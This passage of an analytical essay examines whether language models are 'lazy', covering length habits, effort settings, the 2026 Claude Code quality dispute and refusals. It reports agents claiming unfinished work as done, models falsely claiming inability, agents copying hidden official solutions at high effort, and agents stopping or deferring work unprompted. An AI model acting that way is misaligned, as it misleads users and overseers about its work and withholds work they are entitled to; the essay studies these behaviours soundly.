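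Harada and colleagues also had models check their answers against the instructions and correct what they had missed. According to Ma and Liu, this doubled the success rate. Checking would help a careful person who had overlooked something, though a lazy person might also finish the job after someone pointed out the gaps.

People tire and start cutting corners, so a lazy model might be expected to do worse as a conversation gets longer. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts to remember, such as the code name of a project. In every later turn they added 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text, then asked for a short summary or a question that depended on the facts. They expected the models to begin forgetting, but GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right when they stopped after 142 turns, as did DeepSeek after 200. When a user message tried to change the project's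 code name, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

This is weak evidence against the idea that a model becomes less careful during a long conversation. Ma and Liu report their experiments loosely (they describe a model's answer to a puzzle as correct in one place and wrong in another). More importantly, a model has little to skip when it writes a short summary. A better test would ask for the same long list at the beginning of a conversation and again after 150 turns.

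Long inputs can harm a model's work in other ways. According to Ma and Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant material to questions and found that accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as the input grew, even when the model could find and repeat all the information it needed. Irrelevant text can make a problem harder to solve, and a person who got it wrong for that reason would be distracted rather than lazy. A user who sees the answers get worse in a long chat might still conclude that the model had stopped trying.

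### Scorecard

The table sets each prediction against the evidence. The last column gives an explanation of the result that attributes no aversion to effort.

| What "lazy" predicts | What happened | Explanation without laziness |
|---|---|---|
| Exhortation improves the work | It did: exhorted entries won 76.8% of the time, with clear gains in 25 of 28 combinations (Zhou and Ackerman) | An exhortation is also an instruction |
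| Discouragement makes it worse | It did, in five older models (Nahum and colleagues) | "No point in trying hard" is also an instruction |
| A valued reward improves the work | It didn't: favoured outcomes won 51.2% of the time (Zhou and Ackerman), and money gave no uniform gain (Nahum and colleagues) | None needed |
| The model persists more when it cares about the result | It tended to, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 in an exploratory test (Betley and colleagues) | Caution about some recipients, or a liking for others |
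| It avoids dull work more than interesting work of equal length | It usually did when it could choose, and more so in capable models (Wang and colleagues) | Dull tasks had more ways to go wrong |
| Effort drops in December | Unsettled: Lynch found answers 5% shorter, and Arawjo couldn't reproduce the result | Imitation of human writing |
| More demands lead to more omissions | They did, in the study by Harada and colleagues | A constant chance of missing each demand |
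| Long conversations lead to more omissions | Not in a memory test of 142 and 200 turns (Ma and Liu) | None needed |

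## Learned stopping habits as an explanation

If a model learned during training to end a certain kind of answer at about a certain length, that habit can explain why it stops a list at 12 of 60 addresses, without assuming a motive. Developers can measure such a habit, trace it to its source and change it, which makes this the most detailed alternative to laziness as an explanation.

### One token among thousands

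At each step, the probabilities of all the tokens add up to one, so the stop token's probability depends on how likely the others are. It is close to zero in the middle of a word and much higher after the full stop that ends a paragraph.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* includes a proof that each step can be treated as two draws, the first for whether to stop and the second, if the answer continues, for which token comes next. An answer therefore has a small chance of ending at each step. The researchers found that the number of answers still running fell roughly exponentially with length, as it would if that chance stayed fairly steady.

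The wording of a request can change the risk that a model stops early. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines ways a provider could secretly lengthen a model's answers to bill customers for more tokens. These interventions sharply lowered the average probability of the stop token, and combining two of them generally lowered it little further. Adding "Please do all of them" to a request could likewise make an early ending less likely.

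### What a 3% chance does to a list

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of stopping after each item in a list, whatever the item is. To finish a list of n items, it has to continue after each of the first n − 1:

P(complete list) = 0.97ⁿ⁻¹

| Items requested | Chance of a complete list | Average number of items written | Average share written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 8.8 | 88% |
| 40 | 30% | 23.5 | 59% |
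| 60 | 17% | 28.0 | 47% |

A user who saw these results would probably conclude that the model shirks big jobs, although its chance of stopping was the same after every item. Likewise, if models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the list grows, that fits laziness but doesn't establish it, because a constant chance of stopping would produce the same decline. A better test would compare the same position in lists of different lengths. A system that counted the remaining work against continuing should stop after the fifth item more often when 35 items remain than when five do, while one with a constant chance of stopping should stop there equally often in both cases.

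The same multiplication explains why a translation model can give its highest score to an empty translation, as Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019 (recounted by He, Yang and colleagues, *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, 2026). Suppose the chance of stopping immediately is one in a thousand, and a good translation has 50 tokens with a probability of 80% each. The probability of that exact translation is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000, so the empty text is about 70 times more probable. But the model would still write something 999 times out of 1,000, because the rest of the probability is spread over many possible translations. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, likewise found that the bias towards the wrong length affected the single most probable text but not the whole range of texts a model might produce.

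### Where the habit comes from

#### Example answers

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for articles of between 1,000 and 30,000 words. None wrote much more than about 2,000 words, even though the software allowed far more. Models read much longer documents in the first stage of training, so the researchers suspected that the limit came from the example answers used in post-training.

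Researchers took about 180,000 example conversations and made three smaller sets by removing those with answers longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They then trained a separate copy of the same base model on each set. The longest answers the three models could produce were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Only 0.1% of the original examples had answers longer than 2,000 words.

This experiment is unusually strong evidence because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the ceiling changed too. It also suggests that the habit spreads from older models to newer ones, because developers often train new models on answers written by older ones, and those answers reflect the older models' limits.

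Training with a stop token may teach a model how long its output should be. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) summarises a 2020 study by Newman and colleagues of a small model trained on strings of matching brackets. When trained without a stop token, the model could handle strings up to ten times longer than any it had seen. When trained with one, it seemed to learn a hidden counter that tied it to the lengths in its examples. Learned length habits can also make output too long, as often happens when models that describe pictures are trained on long captions.

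#### Ratings and penalties

After learning from examples, many models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate reward model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them, and training then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that this made answers longer in all three settings they tried. On general questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length.

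The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on general questions and 64% of the time in conversations, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary training. The judges may have favoured length, and the models being trained were small ones from 2023.

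All this pushes towards long answers, the opposite of what users complained about that year. But developers can also train models to give shorter ones. When Singhal and colleagues penalized length in the conversation setting, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94. In the other two settings, the same penalty stopped the training from working. A company that wanted more concise or cheaper answers could apply a penalty of this kind and get a model that not only chats less but also ends long jobs early. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened with GPT-4.

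#### Abbreviation as good manners

Placeholders probably have a different source. A programmer answering a question on a forum usually shows only the lines that matter and replaces the rest with a note like "rest of the function unchanged". Tutorials and manuals do the same. This isn't lazy, because the reader already has the other lines and would have to hunt for the change if the writer repeated everything.

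Models learn from a lot of text, such as forum answers, in which a comment like "rest of code unchanged" replaces part of the code. When a model rewrites a file and reaches a section that needs no changes, the first token of such a comment and the first token of the real code are both likely continuations. This kind of omission doesn't involve the stop token, since the answer continues after the comment. The comment suits a forum reader, but a user who wanted to paste in the whole answer ends up with code missing from their file.

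A habit of abbreviating code, learned from training data, would explain why GPT-4 Turbo left fewer placeholders on aider's benchmark when it wrote its edits as unified diffs. A program applies a diff line by line and can't fill in what a comment leaves out, so people who write diffs don't abbreviate them with comments. This evidence is circumstantial. Confirming the explanation would require training one model with abbreviated code and another without, then counting the placeholders each leaves.

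### Output length since 2025

The ceiling that Bai and colleagues measured has risen, but unevenly. In early 2025, *WritingBench* found that most leading models produced at most about 3,000 tokens, or a little over 2,000 English words. By the autumn of 2026, *MA-Bench*, a test of operational planning, recorded average brief lengths from 1,663 words (Gemma 4 31B) to 4,701 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words and exceeded the benchmark's 3,000-word cap in 27 of its 30 briefs. All 50 of GPT-6 Astra's briefs were between 2,146 and 2,504 words. Lengths this consistent look like a property of the model, and a user who expected 4,000 words from Astra would nearly always get less.

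*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for between 16 and 8,192 words. Most did reasonably well on short texts, but none consistently scored above 40 out of 100 on requests for 4,096 words or more. The scoring is strict (an answer 18% too short gets about 40), so a low-scoring answer may still be most of the requested length.

A harder test asked for at least 32,768 words, or about the most a model could produce if its limit was lower. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the target even in the longest tenth of their answers. Most of the others stopped far below their token limits, so the software hadn't cut them off.

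Zhang and colleagues use the term "lazy strategies" for answers that end early or decline the request, sometimes with a false claim of inability. On average, these made up more than 10% of answers to requests for 8,192 words. The refusals also occurred in a base model, which suggests that they come partly from the first stage of training, before models are trained to be cautious.

The researchers also asked models to add a word count to their answers. Models tended to overestimate the length of long texts, and one, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the number the user had requested regardless of how much it had written. A model that overestimates how much it has written can stop too early without any reluctance to continue.

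He et al. asked for texts of 5 to 500 sections and repeated each request five times. For requests of up to 50 sections, models failed in about half of the cases, and above 50 all of them failed. One model might stop after 10 of 40 sections with a remark such as "I hope these sections are helpful". Another would write the first few sections and jump to the last. In a 100-section task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections and about 176 words, with hardly any variation between runs. A steady 3% risk of stopping would have produced very different lengths each time, so this looks more like a fixed response to requests of that size. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may do better.

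These failures may have another cause besides length habits. Models use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier text when choosing the next token. A study by He and colleagues tracked how much attention two small models gave to the instructions in the request. It rose at the start of each new section. In one model, it fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the other, it spiked abnormally just before the model skipped ahead. The researchers call this evidence correlational and list length bias in the training data among other possible causes. If attention is the cause, the failures are closer to losing track of the instructions than to a habit of being brief.

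### Predictions that laziness does not make

Like "lazy", a habit named only after the fact explains nothing, so this account has to predict what will change the behaviour.

The habit explanation predicts that the format of the work should matter, apart from how much work there is. A study by He and colleagues found that models wrote longer and steadier texts when the sections were items such as code functions or mathematical formulas than when they were chapters of a story. They think strict formats guide the model from one section to the next. A worker who disliked tedium would presumably rather write a story than a hundred small functions, so this result is evidence against laziness as well as for habit. However, the models were mostly weaker than the ones in which Wang and colleagues found the strongest aversion to tedium, and Zhang and colleagues found that 14 of 26 models followed length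 instructions best in creative writing.

On this explanation, splitting a job should also help, even though the total amount of work stays the same. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write a plan, then write the text one paragraph at a time, which raised its maximum length from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. On requests for more than 4,000 words, its score for matching the requested length rose from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100, and its quality score rose slightly. At every writing step, the prompt included the original request, the plan and everything written so far, so the size of the whole job was never hidden. If the model had been holding back because there was so much to write, the plan should have made little difference. Someone who defends the word "lazy" can still reply that people also find a big job less daunting in pieces.

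If the risk of stopping is constant, splitting a long request into batches gets the user more items but doesn't make a complete set likely. With a 3% chance of stopping after each item, a user who asks for 40 items in four batches of ten gets 35 on average instead of 23.5, because stopping early loses only the rest of that batch. But the chance that all four batches are complete is only 33%, so the user has to check them. Splitting works much better if the risk rises steeply beyond a familiar length, as it seemed to in Bai and colleagues' models.

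Numbering the items should help for a related reason. After "12." and a finished address, "13." is a very likely next token, and the numbers show how far the list has progressed. Numbering can't fully solve the problem, because the models in He and colleagues' study skipped or dropped sections that the request had explicitly counted. Changing the probabilities directly did work. Their software raised the chance of the next section's title once the current section was long enough, banned stock closing phrases, and set the chance of the stop token to zero until the last section. Without retraining, a small model's average output on a 20,000-word task rose from 445 words to 15,651, and a language model acting as judge scored its writing quality the same as before.

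The result shows that the model was able to write more, but a lazy worker could too. Locking a reluctant clerk in his office could also produce more pages, though he would probably do the work badly if he hated it.

Retraining distinguishes laziness from a learned stopping habit more clearly. Bai and colleagues added 6,000 long examples to the 180,000 ordinary ones, and their models began to write more than 10,000 words when asked. The new examples did not raise the stakes or offer a reward, so someone who thought the original models were lazy would have had no reason to expect longer examples to make them write more.

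### A length habit cannot pick the shorter list

The tedium aversion that Wang and colleagues found is a problem for this account, because they compared tedious and creative work of equal length. A habit that depends only on length would produce the same choices for both.

A second difficulty is that the stop token had no direct part in the result, because the model had to name its choice on the first line, before writing any items. The models that always reason before they answer also chose the longer list more often when the work was creative, which a habit of brevity would not lead them to do.

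So the habit has to depend on the kind of task, and it has to affect which tasks models choose as well as when they stop. Models could have learned this from human writing. People write out forty jokes for fun, but they convert three temperatures and leave the rest to the reader, and they complain about data entry more than about crosswords. Wang and colleagues argue that post-training should work against such a tendency because it rewards models for helping with dull jobs. Without tests on base models, though, it remains possible that pretraining creates the tendency and post-training only weakens it. That would not explain why the tendency is stronger in more capable models, which have usually had more post-training.

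Stopping habits also explain only part of what agents do. An agent with a 3% chance of stopping after each file would get through all 80 files only about 9% of the time, and it wouldn't be unusual for it to open just 11. But that chance wouldn't explain why the agent in Stuart Russell's story reported that all 80 were done. Explaining the report would require a further habit, such as ending every job with the kind of report that usually follows a finished one.

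### Is a task-sensitive habit a preference?

A learned stopping habit that depends on whether a task is tedious starts to resemble a dislike of tedium. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, and take no position on whether models have experiences. By that definition, a habit that reliably leads a model to pick the shorter tedious list is also a preference.

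Training may explain how a model learned to stop early, but "lazy" can still be an accurate description of the habit. A man who hates paperwork because his first job was in a tax office still hates paperwork.

Still, people have many stable dispositions that aren't preferences. Someone who says "um" in every pause doesn't prefer to say it. The habit seems unconnected to anything else the person wants. A preference normally fits with the person's other preferences, gives way when enough is at stake, and leads to the same result by a different route when the usual one is blocked, like the mouse that takes a fifth step to reach the bar.

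Models do fairly well on the first of these. Wang and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). There was no reliable trend in choices between professional tasks once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured one position, first or second, regardless of the option in it.

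The evidence is mixed on whether rewards change this behavior, since they affected which task models chose more clearly than how well models did an assigned one. "Preference" therefore seems to fit a model's choice of task, while "habit" seems to fit how much of an assigned task it completes. A direct test would attach an outcome the model values to the longer of two tedious lists and see whether its aversion to that list weakens.

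*Social Priors* (2026), which describes tedium as "the largest known preference in this literature", uses a design that could also help. It presents the same tasks but varies whether a user needs the result, a third party will use it, or no one will read it. If models avoided tedious work just as much when someone needed it as when no one would read it, their aversion would look more like a reflex than something they weigh against a person's need.

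One could test whether the model is avoiding tedium by letting it write a short program that converts all 160 temperatures. If it is, it should use the program and stop avoiding the longer list. If it has only learned to answer "the shorter one" when a request looks like data entry, its answer should stay the same. The test isn't perfect, because training may also have taught the model to write programs for repetitive jobs.

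Researchers don't yet know whether a preference for interesting work also makes models stop assigned work early. They could test this by assigning tedious and creative lists of equal length, without letting the model choose between them, and measuring the probability of the stop token after each item. If that probability were higher after a converted temperature than after a crossword clue at the same point in the answer, the habit of ending lists early and the preference for interesting work might be the same disposition.

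## Provider limits and rules as an explanation

A company that runs a language model can change how much work the model does without retraining it. The company can cap the length of answers, add a line to the system prompt, lower a setting, delete part of the conversation or block a subject. Users seldom notice such changes at the time, so a model that finished a job on Monday and shortened it on Friday may seem to have stopped trying.

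A learned habit of stopping early doesn't explain a sudden change well, because the habit stays the same until the developers retrain or replace the model. A new limit explains it well, and most limits leave signs that someone can check.

| Constraint | What the user sees | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | The answer breaks off, often in mid-sentence | Read the stop label, if the software returns one |
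| Brevity line in the system prompt | A short answer that ends normally | Remove the line and repeat the request |
| Low effort setting | Quick work with few checks | Raise the setting and repeat the request |
| Discarded context | The model repeats itself or forgets earlier decisions | Start a new session and restate what matters |
| Rule or filter | A refusal, or a weaker answer | Make a request of the same size about another subject |

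An instruction to be brief is hard to detect from the answer alone, because the model ends its turn normally. Someone who knew about the instruction would probably not call the model lazy, just as they would not call a clerk lazy for writing short letters when her manager had told her to.

### The Claude Code dispute of 2026

Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in early 2025. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chip maker AMD's AI group, wrote on the code-sharing site GitHub that Claude Code could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as dating the decline to February.

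#### The log analysis

Laurenzo's evidence was a report on 6,852 logged sessions. It covers 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening a file or running a command) made between 30 January and 1 April. According to a note in a copy by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, Claude wrote the report from the developer's own data.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
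|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

The agent also seemed to be reasoning less. Anthropic had begun to hide the reasoning, so the report estimated its length from another field in the logs, which had correlated closely with it (0.971) while both were visible. By this estimate, the typical stretch of reasoning shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in early March.

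The developer had also written a script that the report calls a "laziness guard". It searched the agent's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and "should I continue?". When it found one, it blocked the agent from stopping and told it to carry on. The guard went off 173 times between 8 and 25 March. The largest group, 73, came from messages in which the agent blamed a fault on earlier code. Another 40 came from requests for permission and 18 from proposals to stop.

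#### Doubts about the logs

These figures describe the work of one developer, who in early March went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, spread over ten projects. The baseline is also small, since the percentages in the report imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the third. The agent read 21.8 files per edit in the last days of January and 6.3 in the following week, so the steepest fall happened within the period that the report calls good.

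The guard's count is the weakest part. The report lists no alarms before 8 March, but the developer added each phrase after the agent had used it, so the guard could hardly have caught anything in the weeks before he wrote it. The report's categories add up to 149 and its daily counts to 176, when both should come to 173. The guard also searched for phrases such as "existing bug" anywhere in a message, so an agent that correctly reported an old bug would set it off.

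In replies to Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, one user wrote that Claude had correctly identified old faults in his projects. Another had asked Claude to delete a failing test, and came back to find it repeatedly trying to fix the test instead.

Other programmers raised further doubts in *Issue*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. One pointed to an independent tracker that showed no decline. Another suspected the code itself, because the developer had merged 191,000 lines in a weekend and an overgrown codebase alone might make an agent do worse. Several people who split their work into small, closely specified steps had noticed nothing wrong.

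Some of the other supporting evidence was also poor. According to VentureBeat (2026), a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, the model many of these users were running, had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% accuracy on a hallucination test. Researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run used six tasks and the second used 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell from 87.6% to 85.4%. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) also mentions habituation, in which people's expectations rise until they notice flaws they once overlooked.

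The logs are still evidence despite these objections. Rising expectations can't change how many files an agent opens before it edits one. A new way of working or a messier codebase could affect that number, but so could a change Anthropic made.

#### Three changes at Anthropic

Cherny first replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He also named two changes to the reasoning itself. On 9 February, Anthropic had made "adaptive thinking" the default, which lets the model decide how long to reason. In early March, it had lowered the default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6 to medium, and he told users how to raise it.

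On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model itself.

Anthropic changed the default effort from high to medium on 4 March, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results much faster. Users were told how to change the setting, but most stayed on the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

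The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it in later steps. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software cleared it at every later turn of that session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

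The third was an instruction to be brief. On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a line to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew it on 20 April.

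Each of these behaviors can be explained without a motive in the model, though each resembles a familiar human failing. An agent seems careless at medium effort, distracted without its earlier reasoning, and curt under a 25-word limit. The bug is a particularly clear case, because the agent had done the reasoning and the software then discarded it.

#### The missing month

Anthropic's account doesn't cover the decline Laurenzo noticed in February. By the week of 16 February, the agent in the logs was already down to 2.8 reads per edit, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The account explains the guard's alarms little better. They all came between 8 and 25 March, before the bug and the brevity line existed, so only the lower default effort could have contributed to them. The report's author wrote on Hacker News that he had been running at maximum effort. If so, the lower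 default shouldn't have affected him either. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, which is true of the kinds of symptom but not of their dates.

Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible cause of the February decline, though Anthropic's account doesn't list it. Cherny himself gave some evidence that it contributed. Posting on Hacker News as bcherny, he reported on five sessions that a user had sent him. All had run at high effort, but the agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested that users switch adaptive thinking off for now. One user in the *Issue* discussion found that this, together with high effort, restored the old performance, but the user who had sent the sessions found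 that it didn't.

Other users also had trouble that the default effort setting can't explain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who set effort to the maximum and still found the agent "extremely sloppy".

Of all the changes, adaptive thinking comes closest to what people mean by laziness, because the model skipped reasoning that it was capable of and that the task needed. But it may have misjudged how hard the question was rather than avoided unwelcome work. The turns that Cherny described involved looking up small facts, which a model could easily think it knew from memory. One could test this by comparing questions that look easy but need a check with tedious questions that obviously need one. A model that misjudges difficulty would skip reasoning mainly on the first kind, and a model averse to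 tedium would skip it on the second.

Many users blamed a shortage of computing power instead. Anthropic denied to Axios that the lower effort setting was related to a shortage. But it did say that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that computing power was a constraint across the industry, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders can't settle this, just as they couldn't settle whether OpenAI was saving money in 2023. If the users are right, the company reduced the model's effort to save computing power, and the model itself wasn't being lazy.

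### What an effort setting controls

The name "effort" suggests that a low setting makes a model try less hard, and some developers do build something like this into their models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Inkling's developers trained it with a penalty for every token, linked to the effort value. Kimi K3's developers penalized it during training for exceeding a token budget on each problem. Other models work differently. When Alibaba's Qwen3 reaches its limit, for example, the software interrupts its reasoning, so the model doesn't choose to stop there.

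A charge per token can be written as:

training reward = score − λ × tokens used

where λ is the price of a token. Suppose an extra check takes 2,000 tokens and raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 93%. With λ at 0.00001, the check gains 0.03 and costs 0.02, so training favours running it. With λ at 0.00002, it costs 0.04, and training favours skipping it. A model trained this way has effort counted against its work, which is one of the possible meanings of "unwelcome" effort. But its developers set the price, and the user then chooses the effort level, so at a low setting the model does what the user or provider selected.

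Even a conscientious worker would spend little effort on an easy job if he weighed effort against results. Sun and colleagues tested whether models do the same. They ran eight models at each of their effort settings on two sets of questions, in mathematics and science, and two sets of agent tasks. They then looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every setting, where more effort could not improve the result.

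Costs still rose, and on some of these tasks the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Each easy software repair with GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at extra high effort, and the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting behaves "more like a fixed multiplier on computation" than a budget that the model fits to the difficulty of the task.

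If the multiplier also applies when effort is reduced, lowering a default cuts reasoning on hard jobs as well as easy ones. That would explain why Anthropic's change to medium effort looked harmless across most tasks but angered people with long, complicated ones. The comparison doesn't show what happens on hard jobs, since it covered only tasks that a model had solved at every setting.

Three other results fit badly with the everyday meaning of effort:

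- Switching reasoning off didn't always save work. On tasks it could solve at any setting, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls on average with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.58 times as high.
- Higher effort led to more copying. In one test, the official solution was hidden in the history of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high. Someone who regards looking up the answer as laziness would expect the opposite.
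- Higher effort sometimes came with a worse result. When Sol went from high to extra high on a set of 89 jobs, it solved five new ones and failed eight that it had solved before.

The third result could be luck, because the researchers ran each agent job only once at each setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such losses were about as common as chance would produce. For the same reason, a user who raises the effort setting once and gets a better answer hasn't shown that the lower setting caused the worse one.

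Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest setting and switching to the highest only when a check shows the work has failed. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest setting, for every model and benchmark. The method depends on a reliable check, which a programmer with automatic tests has but a person reading an essay usually doesn't.

### Refusals that follow a rule

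A rule bars requests by subject, whereas an aversion to effort should lead a system to refuse long or dull work. Claude declined to draw Sonic the Hedgehog because of copyright. Drawing him takes no more work than drawing any other cartoon hedgehog, so saving effort can't have been the reason.

When Claude refused an Android Authority writer's story, the writer took the refusal for a kind of unwillingness, but also guessed that Anthropic had tightened its safety measures. The second guess fits the story's subject better, because the story cast doubt on religious claims and a story about something else would have been just as much work. However, a strict rule against the subject would also have blocked the same prompts in a new conversation, where Claude accepted them. If a rule was involved, it was probably a cautious tendency from training, which makes refusal more likely but not certain.

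Some rules take effect without a visible refusal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent certain requests to an older, weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. Anthropic also announced safeguards against people using Claude to develop competing models. According to the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective, for example by modifying the prompt. The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

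Very few users would encounter such a measure. Those who did would get worse work with no explanation, and could hardly tell from the answer alone that the model wasn't simply failing to try. They might discover the measure by repeating the request with a different subject.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models increasingly hard puzzles of this kind. According to VentureBeat, the models' performance on the hardest versions fell to zero, and their reasoning also began to get shorter. The Apple researchers took this as a sign that the models were, in effect, "giving up".

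Critics replied that the models had run into limits on the length of their output. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that needs ten tokens to write a move and can write 64,000 tokens in all could write out the solution for 12 discs but not for 13.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
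| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, if the reasoning is short |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |

On these assumptions, a model that fails at 13 discs hasn't given up, because the answer doesn't fit in the space. A failure at ten discs needs another explanation, which might be simple error. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will get all 1,023 moves right only about 36% of the time.

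The shrinking reasoning is harder to explain by a cap alone. If a cap were the only limit, the model's reasoning should get longer until it reached the cap. Shorter reasoning suggests that something made the model stop earlier. It could have learned in training that very long answers are rare, or it could have recognised that the full list wouldn't fit. Similarly, a person who stopped after seeing that a puzzle needed 8,191 moves might be giving up, or might have sensibly judged that there wasn't enough paper.

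A tester could ask the model for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, which takes about as many tokens for 13 discs as for seven. Success would show that the model knew the method and had failed to list the moves because of the list's length. It wouldn't rule out an aversion to long work, because the program is short. To tell whether an output cap or an aversion caused the failure, the tester would have to ask for the same list under a different cap, or let the model write the list over several answers, with the position of the discs restated each time.

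### Context anxiety

Developers use the term "context anxiety" for an agent wrapping up early because it treats its context window as nearly full. A conversation that fills the window can't simply continue, but the agent stops well before that point, sometimes with most of the space unused.

Several reports in the Claude Code dispute resemble this. Four of the guard's alarms came from messages that gave the session's length as a reason to stop, such as saying it was "getting long". In the *Issue* discussion, one user reported that Claude had begun writing things like "I've been burning too many tokens". Another said that after he let the agent learn his deadline, it suggested putting tasks aside because only a few days were left, and told him that it was late and he should go to bed. These are anecdotes, and the agent's stated reason for stopping is weak evidence of the real one.

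But if the agent really does stop because it estimates that little space remains, it is like a hiker who turns back at three o'clock because he thinks it gets dark at four. If sunset is at eight, he is mistaken rather than lazy, and telling him when the sun sets is the way to get him to the summit.

The two explanations predict different behavior on a long job. A lazy agent should cut the job short even at the start of a new session. An agent that misjudges how much space it has left should finish the job in a new session but cut it short near the end of an old one, and telling it accurately how much space is left should help more than offering a reward. The guard answered such messages with "Sessions are unlimited. Continue working." This reply combined information with an order, so it didn't separate the two explanations. A better test would give some agents only the information and others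 only the order.

A third possibility is that the agent has learned a habit. Long conversations between people often end with someone remarking on the time, so an agent trained on many of them might make such a remark and then stop, without estimating how much space it has left. If so, telling it accurately how much space remains should make little difference.

### Fifty product descriptions requested, twelve delivered

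A shop owner asks a writing tool built on a language model for 50 product descriptions of about 25 words each. She gets 12 and a polite closing sentence. An output cap is unlikely, because the answer ends properly and is only about 300 words long. A content rule is also unlikely, because the other 38 products are no more sensitive than the first 12. The remaining explanations are an aversion to effort, a learned habit of stopping after about a dozen items, or a line in the tool's system prompt such as "keep answers short".

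The owner can try four changes. The table uses invented figures to show the chance of getting a full list after each change, under each explanation. A plain retry has a 20% chance under every explanation, because answers vary at random.

| Change | Aversion to effort | Stopping habit | Brevity line |
|---|---|---|---|
| She offers a reward | 60%, since finishing now counts for more | 20%, since the habit doesn't depend on the stakes | 20%, since the line still applies |
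| She numbers the items from 1 to 50 | 25%, since the work is the same | 60%, since each number makes the next one likely | 25%, since the answer is still long |
| She asks for five batches of ten | 30%, since the total work is the same | 80%, since ten items are within the habit | 70%, since each answer is short |
| She has the brevity line removed | 20% | 20% | 85% |

The 60% figure for a reward favours the aversion explanation more than the evidence does, because models in the reward experiments wrote no better when the reward was an outcome they preferred.

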